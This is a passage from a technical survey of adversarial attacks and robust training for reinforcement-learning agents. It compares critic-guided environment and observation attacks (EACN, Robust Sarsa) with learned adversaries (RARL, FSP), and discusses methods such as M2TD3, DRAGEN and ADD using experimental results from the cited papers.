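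M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization in 13 of the 19 tasks, and SoftM2TD3 did in 15. Domain randomization had a higher average return than M2TD3 in 13 tasks. In the Ant task, M2TD3's average return was about 14% lower than domain randomization's, but its worst-case return was two and a half times as high. The standard errors in that task were below 150, so the gain is clear. In the walker task, the standard errors were about 400 for each method, so a gap of 640 could be due to chance.

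In the last row, domain randomization outperformed M2TD3 even in the worst case. M2TD3 is designed to find the policy with the best possible worst case, so it failed to find that policy here. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimizing a worst case is less stable than optimizing an average. If the return varies little across the range, raising the average also raises the minimum, so domain randomization, the easier method, does better.

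The table exaggerates the lead over the learned adversary, because RARL ran on DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3. With both methods on DDPG, the parameter-conditioned critic still had a higher worst-case return in all 19 tasks. For the pole, it scored 649, compared with 153 for RARL. Tanabe and colleagues also tested external forces, RARL's usual attack, with both methods on TD3 and five training runs each. They estimated the worst case by training new adversaries against the finished agents. M2TD3 scored 2,640 on the hopper and 4,260 on the walker, compared with 820 and 3,110 for RARL.

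Keeping several candidates seems to improve the worst-case return. In the pole task, that return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. With five candidates, it fell to 541 when the program did not replace those that were rarely the worst. Replacing candidates that were too close together made little difference. The standard errors were roughly 90 to 145, so the gain from five to ten candidates is uncertain.

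### Why the chosen parameters may not be the worst

Tanabe and colleagues say M2TD3 may train against the wrong ω because its search is incomplete, its critic is undertrained, or Q differs from the total reward.

The search takes one gradient step at a time while the agent keeps changing, so the worst point may change before a candidate reaches it. A candidate may also get stuck in a local minimum.

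An undertrained critic can give inaccurate values for parameters that have become rare in its training data. If it overestimates the value of a certain friction, the program will seldom choose that friction, so the agent will collect little experience to correct the error.

Even a perfect critic could lead to the wrong choice of parameters, because Q discounts later rewards and the test does not. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99. The robot earns 3 per step until the end with a heavy torso, and 4 per step with a light one but falls after 300 steps. The discounted returns from the start are about 300 for the heavy torso and 380 for the light one, so the heavy torso is worse by the critic's estimate. But the total rewards are 3,000 and 1,200, so the light torso is much worse in the test. J adds another error because it averages over stored states from many parameter settings instead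 of the states the robot would reach under ω̂.

### Searching through images and objects

Friction is a single number with a known range, but a mug's surface consists of thousands of points, and moving them independently rarely produces another mug. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, proposed DRAGEN, which searches a compressed description of the environment. An autoencoder learns this description from a set of training environments. Its encoder network turns an image or object into a short vector z, and its decoder network turns z back into an image or object. The decoder plays the same role as EACN's modifier M, because small changes to z tend to produce plausible environments.

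A third network, the cost predictor C(z), estimates how badly the current policy performs in the environment that z describes. Ren and Majumdar train it on the policy's measured cost in each environment, obtained by running the simulator. Unlike Q, it rates a whole environment and needs no state or action. The attack starts from the vector z₀ of an existing environment and repeats the step

z ← z + η∇( C(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖ )

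where η is the step size and λ penalizes distance from the original. The penalty comes from a Wasserstein uncertainty set, as in the derivation of SCPO, but here the set contains distributions over whole environments. The program stops once the predicted cost has risen by a chosen amount, decodes the new z, and adds the result to the training set. It then retrains the policy, and later the autoencoder and predictor, for 30 rounds in all.

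This works only if the predictor's slope is meaningful. Ren and Majumdar limit how fast C can change with z, so that environments with very different costs lie far apart. They also found that the measured cost has to be graded. When they recorded only whether a robot arm lifted an object, the search did not produce a useful variety of shapes. They then tested the grasp at ten friction levels and used the lowest level at which it succeeded as the cost.

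In one experiment, a camera on a pendulum faced a picture of a handwritten digit, and the agent had to swing the pendulum up using only the camera's images. Ren and Majumdar trained agents on 200 images of one digit at a time, tested them on a different collection of handwriting, and averaged the scores over ten runs. A score of 0 means the pendulum hung still, and 1 means the agent did as well as one that receives the pendulum's true state. For the digit 6, agents trained with DRAGEN scored 0.842, compared with 0.733 for agents trained without added images and 0.756 for the best of three standard ways of altering images. DRAGEN had the highest score for six of the seven digits, though its lead was negligible for the digit 4.

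A variant of DRAGEN that moved z a similar distance in random directions, instead of along the predictor's gradient, scored lower than DRAGEN for all seven digits, by 0.045 on average. A second variant, which followed the gradient of a predictor with no limit on its slope, did worse than random movement for five of the seven, so a predictor without that limit can be worse than none.

The size of the attack also affected performance. DRAGEN's usual target was an increase in predicted cost equal to 20% of the cost's range. When the target was 40%, the score for the digit 6 fell to 0.654, lower than the score from training without added images.

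Ren and Majumdar also trained a robot arm to grasp objects in simulation and then tested it on 40 real ones. Three DRAGEN policies lifted 39, 39 and 38 of them. Three policies trained with domain randomization, which assembled random shapes, lifted 36 each, and three trained on the original objects alone lifted 34, 34 and 33. Every DRAGEN policy beat every domain randomization policy, but only by two or three objects. Training took about six hours with DRAGEN, eight with domain randomization and four with the original objects alone.

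### Generating layouts that are hard but solvable

An attacker who can redraw a maze can wall off the goal, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. Researchers in unsupervised environment design, the automatic generation of training environments, therefore often maximize regret instead of minimizing return. Regret is the best return any policy could earn in an environment minus the agent's return there. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that an unsolvable environment has a regret of at most zero, so maximizing regret does not favor such environments.

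The best possible return is usually unknown. One remedy is to train a second agent and use its return instead, but this gives no gradient with respect to the layout. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, obtained one by training an environment critic. Their method, ADD, gives this critic a layout and trains it to predict the distribution of the agent's episode returns, divided into bins. The targets are the returns that the agent actually earned. ADD then estimates regret from the predicted distribution as

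regret ≈ average of the best few per cent of returns − average of all returns

The first term, a conditional value at risk, stands in for the maximum because it is differentiable.

The layouts come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Before the agent starts training, the program adds noise to random valid layouts and trains the model to find the direction back. Starting from pure noise and taking many small steps in that direction produces a new layout. ADD adds β times the gradient of the estimated regret to each step. In theory, this generates a layout ω with a probability proportional to

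exp(β × regret(ω))

which is EWoK's exponential formula applied to whole layouts. With β = 5, a maze with a regret of 0.6 is about 12 times as likely as one with a regret of 0.1. Easier mazes remain possible, so the training set stays varied. The diffusion model itself needs no retraining as the agent improves, because only the critic has to follow the agent.

Chung and colleagues tested ADD on mazes the agent could only partly see and on a two-legged walker crossing rough terrain. Agents trained with ADD performed better in unfamiliar environments than those trained with the competing methods. After training, the same critic can guide the generator towards layouts where the agent earns a specified return, which can be used to build a benchmark with several levels of difficulty.

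The regret estimate compares the agent with its own best results instead of the best possible policy, so it is too low when the agent rarely succeeds at a solvable task. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and the first term averages the best 10% of returns. The estimate is 0.5 for a maze that the agent solves half the time, and it peaks at 0.9 when the success rate is 10%. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 1% and to 0 if the agent never succeeds, although the true regret in both cases is close to 1 if the maze is solvable. A maze with no route to the goal also gets an estimate of 0. The estimate is too high when the outcome depends purely on luck, such as a coin toss, where it is 0.5 although no policy could do better.

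More recent work has tried to improve such estimates. *TRACED* (2025) proposes another approximation of regret and includes ADD among its baselines. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), Mead, Lacerda and colleagues argue that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. They propose Maximised Negative Advantage, a measure that outperformed the existing ones in their experiments.

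ADD's critic also has to rate layouts while they are still noisy. Li, Amir and Prorok (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models*, built on ADD's code for the opposite purpose, designing warehouses and wind farms in which agents get higher returns. They found that a critic trained on noisy layouts predicted returns poorly, and that stronger guidance produced invalid layouts. Their method, DiCoDe, first estimates the finished layout at each step and uses the critic to rate that estimate. It also moves the estimate to the nearest valid layout, for example by separating overlapping shelves.

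DiCoDe's environment critic is trained on value estimates from the agents' critic instead of on episode returns. The value of the starting state estimates the return for the whole episode, and it varies less than the return from a single run. This works only if the starting state contains the layout, so it would not work for hidden parameters such as friction. In a warehouse task, DiCoDe earned 39% more reward than the previous best method with 66% fewer simulation steps. Li and colleagues expect their way of guiding the diffusion model to work for adversarial layouts too, but they tested it only on cooperative design.

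## How much damage the attack does, and when the critic misleads it

Most of the attacks described so far use a critic to predict what will hurt the agent. They can be compared with learned adversaries, which find harmful changes by trial and error and don't need the agent's critic. In simulated driving, critic-based attacks did more damage when the changes were small, but learned adversaries did more when they could make large changes.

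### Adversaries that learn by trial and error

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, the best-known method with a learned adversary. Like Morimoto and Doya's method, RARL treats simulator errors as extra forces, but it uses deep networks for both the agent and the adversary. At every step, both observe the same state and act at the same time. If the agent receives reward r, the adversary receives −r. The adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the robot, such as the hopper's foot or both of the walker's feet, and the limit on these forces corresponds to ε.

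The agent and the adversary take turns training, each while the other's weights stay fixed. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over when the cart stood still. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel. The agent then had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling, which could take the cart out of bounds. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the agent could have slowed the cart to steady the pole.

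Training the agent and the adversary together is difficult. Ideally, training ends at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy, but *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes this point as typically hard to find. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that RARL can be unstable even in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. These difficulties matter less when the agent has stopped learning, because it is then part of the adversary's environment and the adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

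Fictitious self-play (FSP), as Schott and colleagues describe it, gives the adversary two networks. An attack network uses reinforcement learning to do as much damage as possible to the current agent, and an averaging network learns to imitate the attack network's average behaviour over all of training. The agent faces attacks from both. If the attack network keeps moving cars in from the left, the agent learns to guard its left side. When the attack network then switches to the right, the agent may forget its earlier defence. The averaging network continues to produce attacks from both sides, so the agent has to maintain both defences.

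RARL and FSP also have semi-cooperative versions, which reward the adversary partly for keeping its disturbances small. The adversary's reward becomes w·r_c − (1 − w)·r, where r_c is higher for smaller disturbances and w is the weight on r_c. This should make the disturbances more realistic, though somewhat less damaging.

### The test on an undefended driver

Schott and colleagues compared these adversaries with gradient attacks in HighwayEnv. They trained a PPO agent for a million steps in light traffic without attacks, then measured how well it drove under attacks of different sizes. The agent had the observations and actions described earlier and changed speed in steps of 5 m/s. The other cars followed a simple driving program, and the environment attacks changed their positions and speeds.

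Schott and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and averaged 200 episodes for each. With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the experiment can establish only fairly large differences. They published the results as a graph without a table, so the order of the attacks is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

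At small ε, EACN and EAAN (the variant guided by the actor) did more damage than RARL and FSP. Schott and colleagues attribute this to noise. A small perturbation changes the agent's reward only slightly, while random differences in traffic change it a lot, so the adversary has trouble learning which perturbations work. For example, if rewards varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 and the best perturbation lowered the agent's reward by 1 on average, the adversary would need about 3,200 episodes with that perturbation and 3,200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. It would need only 32 of each if the perturbation lowered the reward by 10.

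The critic also learned from noisy rewards, but the gaps between cars varied much more during its training, from a few metres to open road. It learned how the return changed over that range, so its slope gives an estimate of the effect of a 1 m change. Measuring that effect directly would take thousands of episodes.

This advantage comes from the adversary's limited training. EACN is a fixed rule that assigns a perturbation to each state, so an adversary with the same controls, a large enough network and unlimited experience could learn that rule or a better one, and do at least as much damage.

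At large ε, the order reversed, and RARL and FSP did more damage than EACN and EAAN. A large perturbation gives a learned adversary a clear signal and takes EACN beyond the range where the critic is nearly linear. Schott and colleagues add that learned adversaries can plan attacks that take effect over a long period, but they warn that disturbances of this size are much less realistic.

EACN did more damage than EAAN, as expected, because EACN lowers the predicted return while EAAN only makes the agent hesitate. Both did more damage than the observation attacks, which don't change the traffic itself. Of the observation attacks, OAAN, which is guided by the actor, was stronger than OACN, which makes the agent see dangers that aren't there. The agent's reactions to those dangers may be harmless.

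Schott and colleagues do not describe a control in which the other cars moved the same distance in a random direction. EAAN is a partial substitute because it changes the same cars by the same amount. EACN does more damage than EAAN, which is evidence that the critic's direction contains useful information. A random control would show how much of the damage comes from the direction and how much from disturbing the traffic at all.

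### Attacks that prepare for later attacks

V assumes that the agent will drive on undisturbed, but EACN attacks again at the next decision. Let W(s) be the expected return if the attacker always chooses the most harmful sequence of perturbations. It obeys its own Bellman equation:

W(s) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E[ r + γW(s′) ]

where r and s′ follow from the agent's action in the perturbed state s + δ. EACN minimizes the same expression with V in place of W.

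For example, the agent may be following a car while the left lane is empty. One attack moves the car ahead closer, which lowers V from 10 to 9. The agent changes lane, and later attacks reduce its return to 8. Another attack puts a second car in the left lane. This lowers V only to 9.5 because the agent can stay where it is. But the attacker can then move the car ahead closer when the agent can't change lane, and the return falls to 3. EACN chooses the first attack because it lowers V more. An adversary that learns from whole episodes can discover that blocking the lane first does more harm.

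The difference between V and W shrinks as ε gets smaller, because later attacks do little when they barely move anything. This helps explain why ignoring later attacks hurts EACN more when ε is large.

### What the critic never learns

Even for a single perturbation, EACN needs the critic's slope to be accurate, but ordinary training fits only the critic's values. Suppose the true value is 10 + 3x, where x is the gap to the car ahead in units of 100 m. A critic that outputs 10 + 3x + 0.05 sin(100x) is never wrong by more than 0.05, but its slope varies between −2 and 8. Where the slope is negative, EACN would widen the gap and help the agent.

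A critic's gradient can also have the right direction when its value estimates have large errors. If the critic outputs exactly half the true value everywhere, its gradient is half as long, but EACN's perturbation is unchanged because the formula divides by the gradient's length. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that a learned value network was off by about 50% from the true value function. Marchesini and Amato (2023) report in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that value networks still get stuck in local optima and have difficulty fitting the actual return. Both findings are reasons for caution, but neither measures the gradient direction that EACN uses.

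*Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) notes that a critic's gradient is not guaranteed to be close to the gradient of the true value function. According to the paper, the problem is particularly severe for networks built from rectifiers, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet, even if its values fit well.

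Later work trains the critic's gradient explicitly. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) proposes MAGE, which fits the gradient of Q with respect to the action as well as Q's value. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) also includes the action gradient in training, and repeats the warning that a small prediction error does not guarantee a useful critic. Both papers use the gradient to improve the actor, as do algorithms such as DDPG and SAC, so a bad gradient is likely to show up as a bad policy. PPO, however, never uses the gradient of V with respect to the observation, so a PPO agent could drive well even if its critic gives EACN poor directions.

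The slope is least reliable in situations the agent rarely visits. In ordinary traffic, a car that is very close usually travels at about the agent's speed, because the agent has already braked. EACN might shorten the gap and raise the closing speed together, and the critic has almost no data on that combination. Tanabe and colleagues warn that an undertrained critic can make M2TD3 choose the wrong friction, and their warning also applies here. When EACN runs during training, the agent visits such states and the critic can learn from them.

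A critic also estimates returns for one particular policy. If a developer later changes the actor without updating the critic, the critic's estimates still apply to the old policy. The same mismatch can occur if the agent sampled its actions during training but always takes the most probable one during testing.

### Fitting a new critic to a fixed agent

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2020, tests how much an attack depends on its critic. The attacks change only what the agent observes. With a Q critic, the right observation attack lowers

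Q(s, π(x + δ))

where π(x + δ) is the action that the agent chooses after seeing the false observation. The true state s stays fixed, so the gradient has to pass from Q through the action to the actor's input. An earlier version of the attack also put the false observation into the critic, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful. In 2026, Schott and colleagues used the corrected form for one of their observation attacks.

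Zhang and colleagues point out that the critic from training may have learned poorly, or its gradient may give no useful direction. They add that this critic is a by-product of training, so the result of a robustness test can depend on a network that the deployed agent does not use. PPO's critic learns V instead of Q, so the attacker can only look for a false observation with a low V. OACN has this weakness, but EACN avoids it by making the perturbed state real.

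Their remedy, Robust Sarsa, trains a new Q network for the finished agent. The attacker runs the agent, records its states, actions and rewards, and minimizes

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first sum fits Q to the observed rewards. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the network may contain narrow dips that match no real loss of reward, and the attack would follow them. Zhang and colleagues start with a tiny neighbourhood around each action and widen it during training. They try several weights and keep the network whose attack leaves the agent with the least reward.

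The attack was tested on PPO agents in MuJoCo. The attacker could change each normalized observation feature by up to 0.075 for the hopper and humanoid, and by up to 0.05 for the walker. The table shows the agents' average rewards over 50 episodes, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack on the observation | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
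| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| V critic from training | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| New Q critic, no penalty | 2,757 | 2,225 | 716 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

On the walker and the humanoid, attacks guided by the training critic did no more damage than random noise. Testing with only these attacks would have made the agents look very robust, but another attack of the same size removed about 80% of their reward.

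Robust Sarsa replaces the V critic with a Q critic, fits it to the finished agent and adds a penalty to smooth it. The table shows that the effect of each change depends on the robot. On the hopper, the attack did less damage with the new Q critic than with the old V critic until the penalty was added, so the improvement came from the penalty. On the humanoid, the Q critic without the penalty did the most damage. In similar tests with DDPG agents, the penalty mattered most for a pendulum. The agent's reward was 1,000 with no attack, and the attack left it unchanged without the penalty but cut it to 92 with the penalty.

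These results come from attacks on observations, so they do not measure how well a critic guides changes to the environment. The training critic may have done poorly here largely because V is not suited to this use. The results still show that an attack can fail because the critic is poor rather than because the agent is robust, and that smoothing a critic can completely change the outcome. A developer using EACN could similarly fit a new V to the finished agent, adding data from slightly perturbed states.

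### Learned adversaries against the same observations

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the critic with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The adversary chooses the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Solving this problem exactly for a fixed agent would give the most damaging attack possible.

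With neural networks, the learned adversary is only an approximate solution, but it still did more damage than Robust Sarsa on all four robots that Zhang and colleagues tested. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary PPO agent earned 7,117 without an attack, 5,761 under the attack with the training critic, 489 under Robust Sarsa and −660 under the learned adversary. Robust Sarsa made the robot stop, while the learned adversary made it run backwards. On Ant, the corresponding rewards were 5,687, 4,934, 268 and −872. Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary were closer on the hopper, where the agent earned 794 and 636, and on the walker, where it earned 1,336 and 1,086. Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for these two attacks and reported the most damaging, which gives both attacks some advantage over the one with the training critic.

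They also built a small grid world that ruled out neural network errors. The agent had to reach a target without stepping on traps, and its policy was optimal as long as it saw its true position. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell made it step on a trap repeatedly. Perfect value estimates therefore do not protect an agent whose policy does not account for false observations.

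Learned adversaries can fail too. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports attacks on walker agents with several kinds of defence. One agent earned a reward of 4,897 without an attack, 5,010 under the learned adversary and only 2,170 under Robust Sarsa. The learned adversary had evidently found nothing harmful. Another agent earned 3,203 under Robust Sarsa and 944 under the learned adversary. A developer who runs only one of these attacks can badly overestimate an agent's robustness. Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of attack, along with attacks that follow the gradient of V for PPO and of Q for SAC.

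In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) criticize gradient attacks for treating each decision separately and ignoring long-term reward. This criticism fits attacks that use the actor better than attacks that use the critic, because the critic estimates long-term reward, although its estimate leaves out later attacks. In their example of a four-wheeled robot, an attacker that spread its budget evenly over the robot's observations made the robot stray a little, but it still reached its goal. When the attacker spent the same budget mostly on observations of what lay in front, the robot ran into hazards and failed. A gradient attack with a Euclidean budget automatically concentrates on the observations that matter most, provided that the critic's gradients are accurate.

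### Checking the prediction in the simulator

A developer can measure the critic's error directly, because a simulator can return to a saved state. The check compares what happens after one perturbation with what would have happened without it:

1. Save a state s from an ordinary episode, and compute the perturbation δ and the perturbed state s′ = M(s, x + δ).
2. Run the agent from s many times without any attack and average the discounted returns.
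3. Do the same from s′, again without further attacks.
4. Subtract the averages to get the true fall in return, and compare it with the predicted fall, ε‖∇V(x)‖.

The runs must use the same policy and γ as the critic's training. They must also be long enough to include distant rewards, because with γ = 0.99, a reward 460 steps away still counts for about 1% of its value.

Measuring a small effect takes many runs. Suppose the return from each state has a standard deviation of 4 and the predicted fall is 0.25. To measure the fall with a standard error of 0.1, the developer needs 3,200 runs from each state. Using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair reduces this number, because the traffic then behaves similarly in both. If the paired returns then have a correlation of 0.9, 320 pairs are enough.

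The developer should also record how far the critic's own output falls when it receives the observation of s′. With this number, the developer can tell an error in the critic from an error in the linear approximation. The figures below are invented to show the main cases.

| Predicted fall, ε‖∇V‖ | Fall in the critic's output | True fall in return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | The prediction is good |
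| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.03 | ε is too large for a linear prediction, or M missed its target |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | The critic is wrong about the perturbed state |

If the linear prediction fails but the critic's output matches the true fall, several short gradient steps may fix the attack. If the critic is wrong, more steps will not help and may make the attack worse by finding the state where the critic's error is largest. The developer then needs better data or a new critic.

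Even a correct prediction does not prove that the critic found the worst direction. As a basic check, the developer can compare the critic's perturbation with a random one of the same length. For a few states, the developer can also change each feature separately and measure the slopes from simulated runs. With the default observation in HighwayEnv, the attack can change 16 features, which are the positions and speeds of four other cars in two directions. At 320 pairs of runs per feature, one state takes 5,120 pairs. This is far too slow for an attack at every decision, but it gives a reference direction for judging the critic's gradient.

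The check measures one perturbation at a time, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over a series of attacks. To measure that harm, the developer has to attack complete episodes and compare the result with that of a learned adversary.

### What a real attacker would need

An outsider who wanted to use EACN against a deployed agent would first need a critic. The simplest way to get one is to steal the critic used in training. Otherwise, the attacker could record the agent's behaviour and fit a new critic, as in Robust Sarsa. An environment attack then needs only the gradient of the fitted V, while the Q-based attack on observations also needs the gradient of the agent's actor. But fitting V requires rewards. Someone watching a car could make a reasonable guess at the reward from its speed and collisions. A penalty for energy use or passenger discomfort would be harder to infer.

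A learned adversary needs no gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that theirs treats the agent as a black box and only has to run it. But it needs a lot of training. At one decision per second, a million training steps take more than 11 days, and many of the attempts would cause visible accidents, so the attacker would realistically need a simulator and a copy of the agent.

The attacker must also be able to carry out the change. In a simulator, M can move a car 3 m between two decisions. Pinto and colleagues call such abilities "super-powers", giving a sudden change in friction or mass as an example. On a real road, the attacker might drive the car in front and brake. If the agent does not react, braking at 3 m/s² for one second shortens the gap by 1.5 m and raises the closing speed by 3 m/s. The earlier motorway example measures gaps in units of 100 m and speeds in units of 40 m/s,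 so this is a perturbation of (−0.015, +0.075). With that example's gradient of (3, −4), the predicted fall in V is 0.345. A perturbation of the same length that could change gap and speed in any combination would lower the predicted V by up to 0.38, so braking achieves about 90% of the largest predicted fall.

In other situations, the attacker may be physically unable to change the state in the harmful direction. The attacker can't shorten the gap while keeping the closing speed the same, or make the road slippery for a single second. A practical attack would therefore list the manoeuvres the attacker's car can perform, predict the state each would lead to, and use the critic to choose among them. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries that worked through actions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe the adversary as acting in the same environment as its victim, where its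 actions changed what the victim observed.

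## Training agents against the attack

A developer can run the attack while the agent learns, so that it practises in states its critic rates as bad. Schott and colleagues designed EACN mainly for this purpose. In their main experiment, agents trained in light traffic under the attack later drove in heavy traffic at least as well as agents trained in heavy traffic. But the evidence comes from two small environments, and the researchers chose the size of the attack by comparing scores in heavy traffic, which was supposed to be unknown during training.

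### The training loop

During training, the program applies an EACN perturbation before each of the agent's decisions. After a batch of steps, PPO updates both networks as usual. The next batch uses the updated critic, so the attack changes as the agent learns, unlike an attack from a fixed adversary. Schott and colleagues warn in their survey that an agent may learn to beat one fixed adversary and stay vulnerable to others. As the agent changes, it also reaches states in which the adversary never trained, where the adversary may behave erratically.

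Training under attack also changes what the critic estimates. Under EACN, the critic learns from rewards that later attacks have reduced, so V comes to estimate the return if the attacks continue in their current form. Each new attack then lowers an estimate that already reflects earlier attacks. In principle, EACN could learn to block the left lane first and then close in on the agent, a sequence that would not result from using a critic from ordinary training. Schott and colleagues did not measure whether this happens.

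All their agents started with 1 million steps of ordinary training in an easy version of the environment. They then continued in different ways:

| Agent | Further training | Steps in which the agent learns under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 million steps in the easy environment | None |
| EACN, EAAN, OACN and OAAN | 2 million steps in the easy environment with the attack running | 2 million |
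| RARL and FSP | 1 million steps to train an adversary, then 1 million to train the agent against it | 1 million |
| Alternating FSP | Adversary and agent take turns of 10,000 steps, up to 2 million in total | 1 million |
| Target | Training in the hard environment | None |

All the attack methods use the same number of simulation steps, but RARL and FSP use half of theirs to train the adversary. An EACN agent therefore gets twice as much practice under attack as a RARL or FSP agent. This comparison is fair for a developer with a limited simulation budget, but less useful for deciding which attack improves an agent more per step of the agent's training. The extra practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because EACN agents improved sharply soon after the attack began.

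### Tests in denser traffic and narrower gaps

In HighwayEnv, the easy environment had a traffic density of 1.0 and the hard one 2.0. Schott and colleagues trained five agents with each method, tested each agent over 200 episodes without attacks, and measured how far it drove.

With ε = 0.05, agents trained against EACN drove farther in the dense traffic than agents trained against any other attack, and slightly farther than the Target agents. FSP helped more than RARL. The best version of FSP, which also rewarded the adversary for keeping disturbances small, reached 2,000 m, still significantly worse than EACN. The version with alternating turns improved sooner than ordinary FSP but ended up weaker. OAAN, the observation attack guided by the actor, helped a little at ε = 0.1. EAAN and OACN did not help.

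Schott and colleagues then varied the traffic density, using the best ε for each method. At a density of 1.0, EACN and FSP agents did about equally well, and both were significantly better than the Baseline agents, even though the Baseline agents had trained at that density for all 3 million steps. EACN's lead over FSP grew as density increased. At every density, EACN agents performed about as well as Target agents.

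In FlappyBird, the bird earns 1 point for every time step it survives. The attack moved the obstacles up or down, and the test narrowed the gap between them from 150 to 100. At a gap of 150, all the attack-trained agents were about as good as the Target agents and better than the Baseline. At 100, EACN agents were significantly better than all the others, including the Target agents.

In FlappyBird, agents trained with obstacles that jumped also performed better when the obstacles were closer together. This suggests that the training transfers, because the attack never changed the size of the gap. The HighwayEnv test is more similar to its attack, since moving cars closer to the agent makes traffic locally denser.

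### Why the other attacks helped less

OACN shows the agent an observation with a lower value while the real state stays the same. Schott and colleagues explain that the agent then learns to treat observations of dangerous states as safe. Suppose OACN makes every gap look 10 m shorter than it is. When the agent sees a 20 m gap, the real gap is 30 m and driving on at full speed usually works, so PPO makes this action more likely at a reading of 20 m. In the test, the readings are correct again, so when the gap really is 20 m, the agent drives as if it were 30 m.

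EACN reduces both the real gap and the reading to 20 m. If driving on leads to a crash, the agent learns this from an accurate observation, and the lesson still applies when the attack stops.

OAAN also gives the agent false observations, but it selects ones that change the agent's decision. The agent brakes late or changes lane at the wrong moment and ends up in a situation that is actually difficult. It can then learn to recover from such situations, and Schott and colleagues attribute OAAN's small benefit to this.

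EAAN changes the real traffic to make the agent less certain of its action. One criticism is that this makes situations unexpected without making them difficult. Schott and colleagues view EAAN more favourably in their survey. They say that an agent trained against it may learn to prefer states where a small change cannot alter its decision, while training against EACN teaches an agent to avoid states where every decision leads to a bad outcome. They consider the two attacks complementary, but add that EAAN can produce unexpected behaviour and that its strength is hard to set.

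EAAN is again a partial control, because it moves the same cars by the same amount as EACN. Agents trained against EAAN did not improve, so the direction of the disturbance matters in training too.

### What the tests leave open

An agent with unlimited training in heavy traffic should drive there at least as well as an agent trained anywhere else. If EACN agents did better than Target agents, the Target agents had not yet learned everything they could. Schott and colleagues suggest that EACN acts as a curriculum, a sequence of gradually harder tasks, while Target agents face hard situations from the start.

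A plausible explanation is that the attacks accumulate. Each EACN perturbation has the same length but starts from the state the previous one left. A weak agent crashes after a few attacks, while a better agent survives long enough for them to build up a more difficult situation. Starting training in the hard version of FlappyBird has a similar problem, because a bird that crashes at the first narrow gap never practises on the second.

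A developer could easily test this hypothesis by raising the traffic density from 1.0 to 2.0 in small steps during training, without any attack. If a curriculum is what helps, these agents should also do better than the Target agents. Schott and colleagues did not run this comparison or train agents in traffic of random density, the simplest form of domain randomization. Domain randomization was often hard to beat in the experiments by Tanabe and colleagues.

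The choice of ε is a more serious problem. Schott and colleagues assume that the target environment is unavailable during training, but they compared values of ε by the agents' scores in that environment. They report that results depend greatly on ε, for EACN and the other methods, and that ε needs careful tuning. A developer without access to the target environment would not have known to choose 0.05.

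Picking the best of several results also makes a method look better than it is. Suppose five values of ε have exactly the same effect and each average score has a standard error of 100 m. The best of the five will be about 116 m above the true average by chance. The other attack methods had the same advantage, so this matters little for comparing EACN with FSP. The Baseline and Target agents did not have it, because they involved no choice of ε. EACN's lead over the Baseline was too large for selection to explain, but its small lead over the Target agents might be partly due to selection.

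A developer could avoid the problem by choosing ε at a density of 1.5 and then testing once at 2.0, but this still assumes the developer knows what will change. An ε chosen for denser traffic may be wrong for a wet road.

Trying many values of ε takes a lot of computation because each one requires new agents. Schott and colleagues argue that the search takes much less with EACN because there is no adversary to retrain, but in their own experiment each value took 2 million further steps with either kind of attack. EACN saves steps only if the agents get equal practice, in which case RARL needs 3 million steps for every 2 million with EACN.

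The two environments also suit the method unusually well, because M has only a few positions and speeds to change.

Schott and colleagues tested the trained agents in harder conditions but not under attack, so their results do not show whether an EACN agent resists EACN, let alone a learned adversary. Resistance to one attack may not carry over to another. The survey by Schott and colleagues describes experiments by Erdem and Üre (2025) in which agents trained against attacks on only their observations or only their actions remained vulnerable to an adversary that divided its budget between the two.

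### Why false observations helped in an earlier study

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that training on false observations can help agents handle a changed environment, despite OACN's failure. Pattanaik and colleagues used critic gradients to choose the false observations, and agents trained on them coped better with changes in mass, length and engine power.

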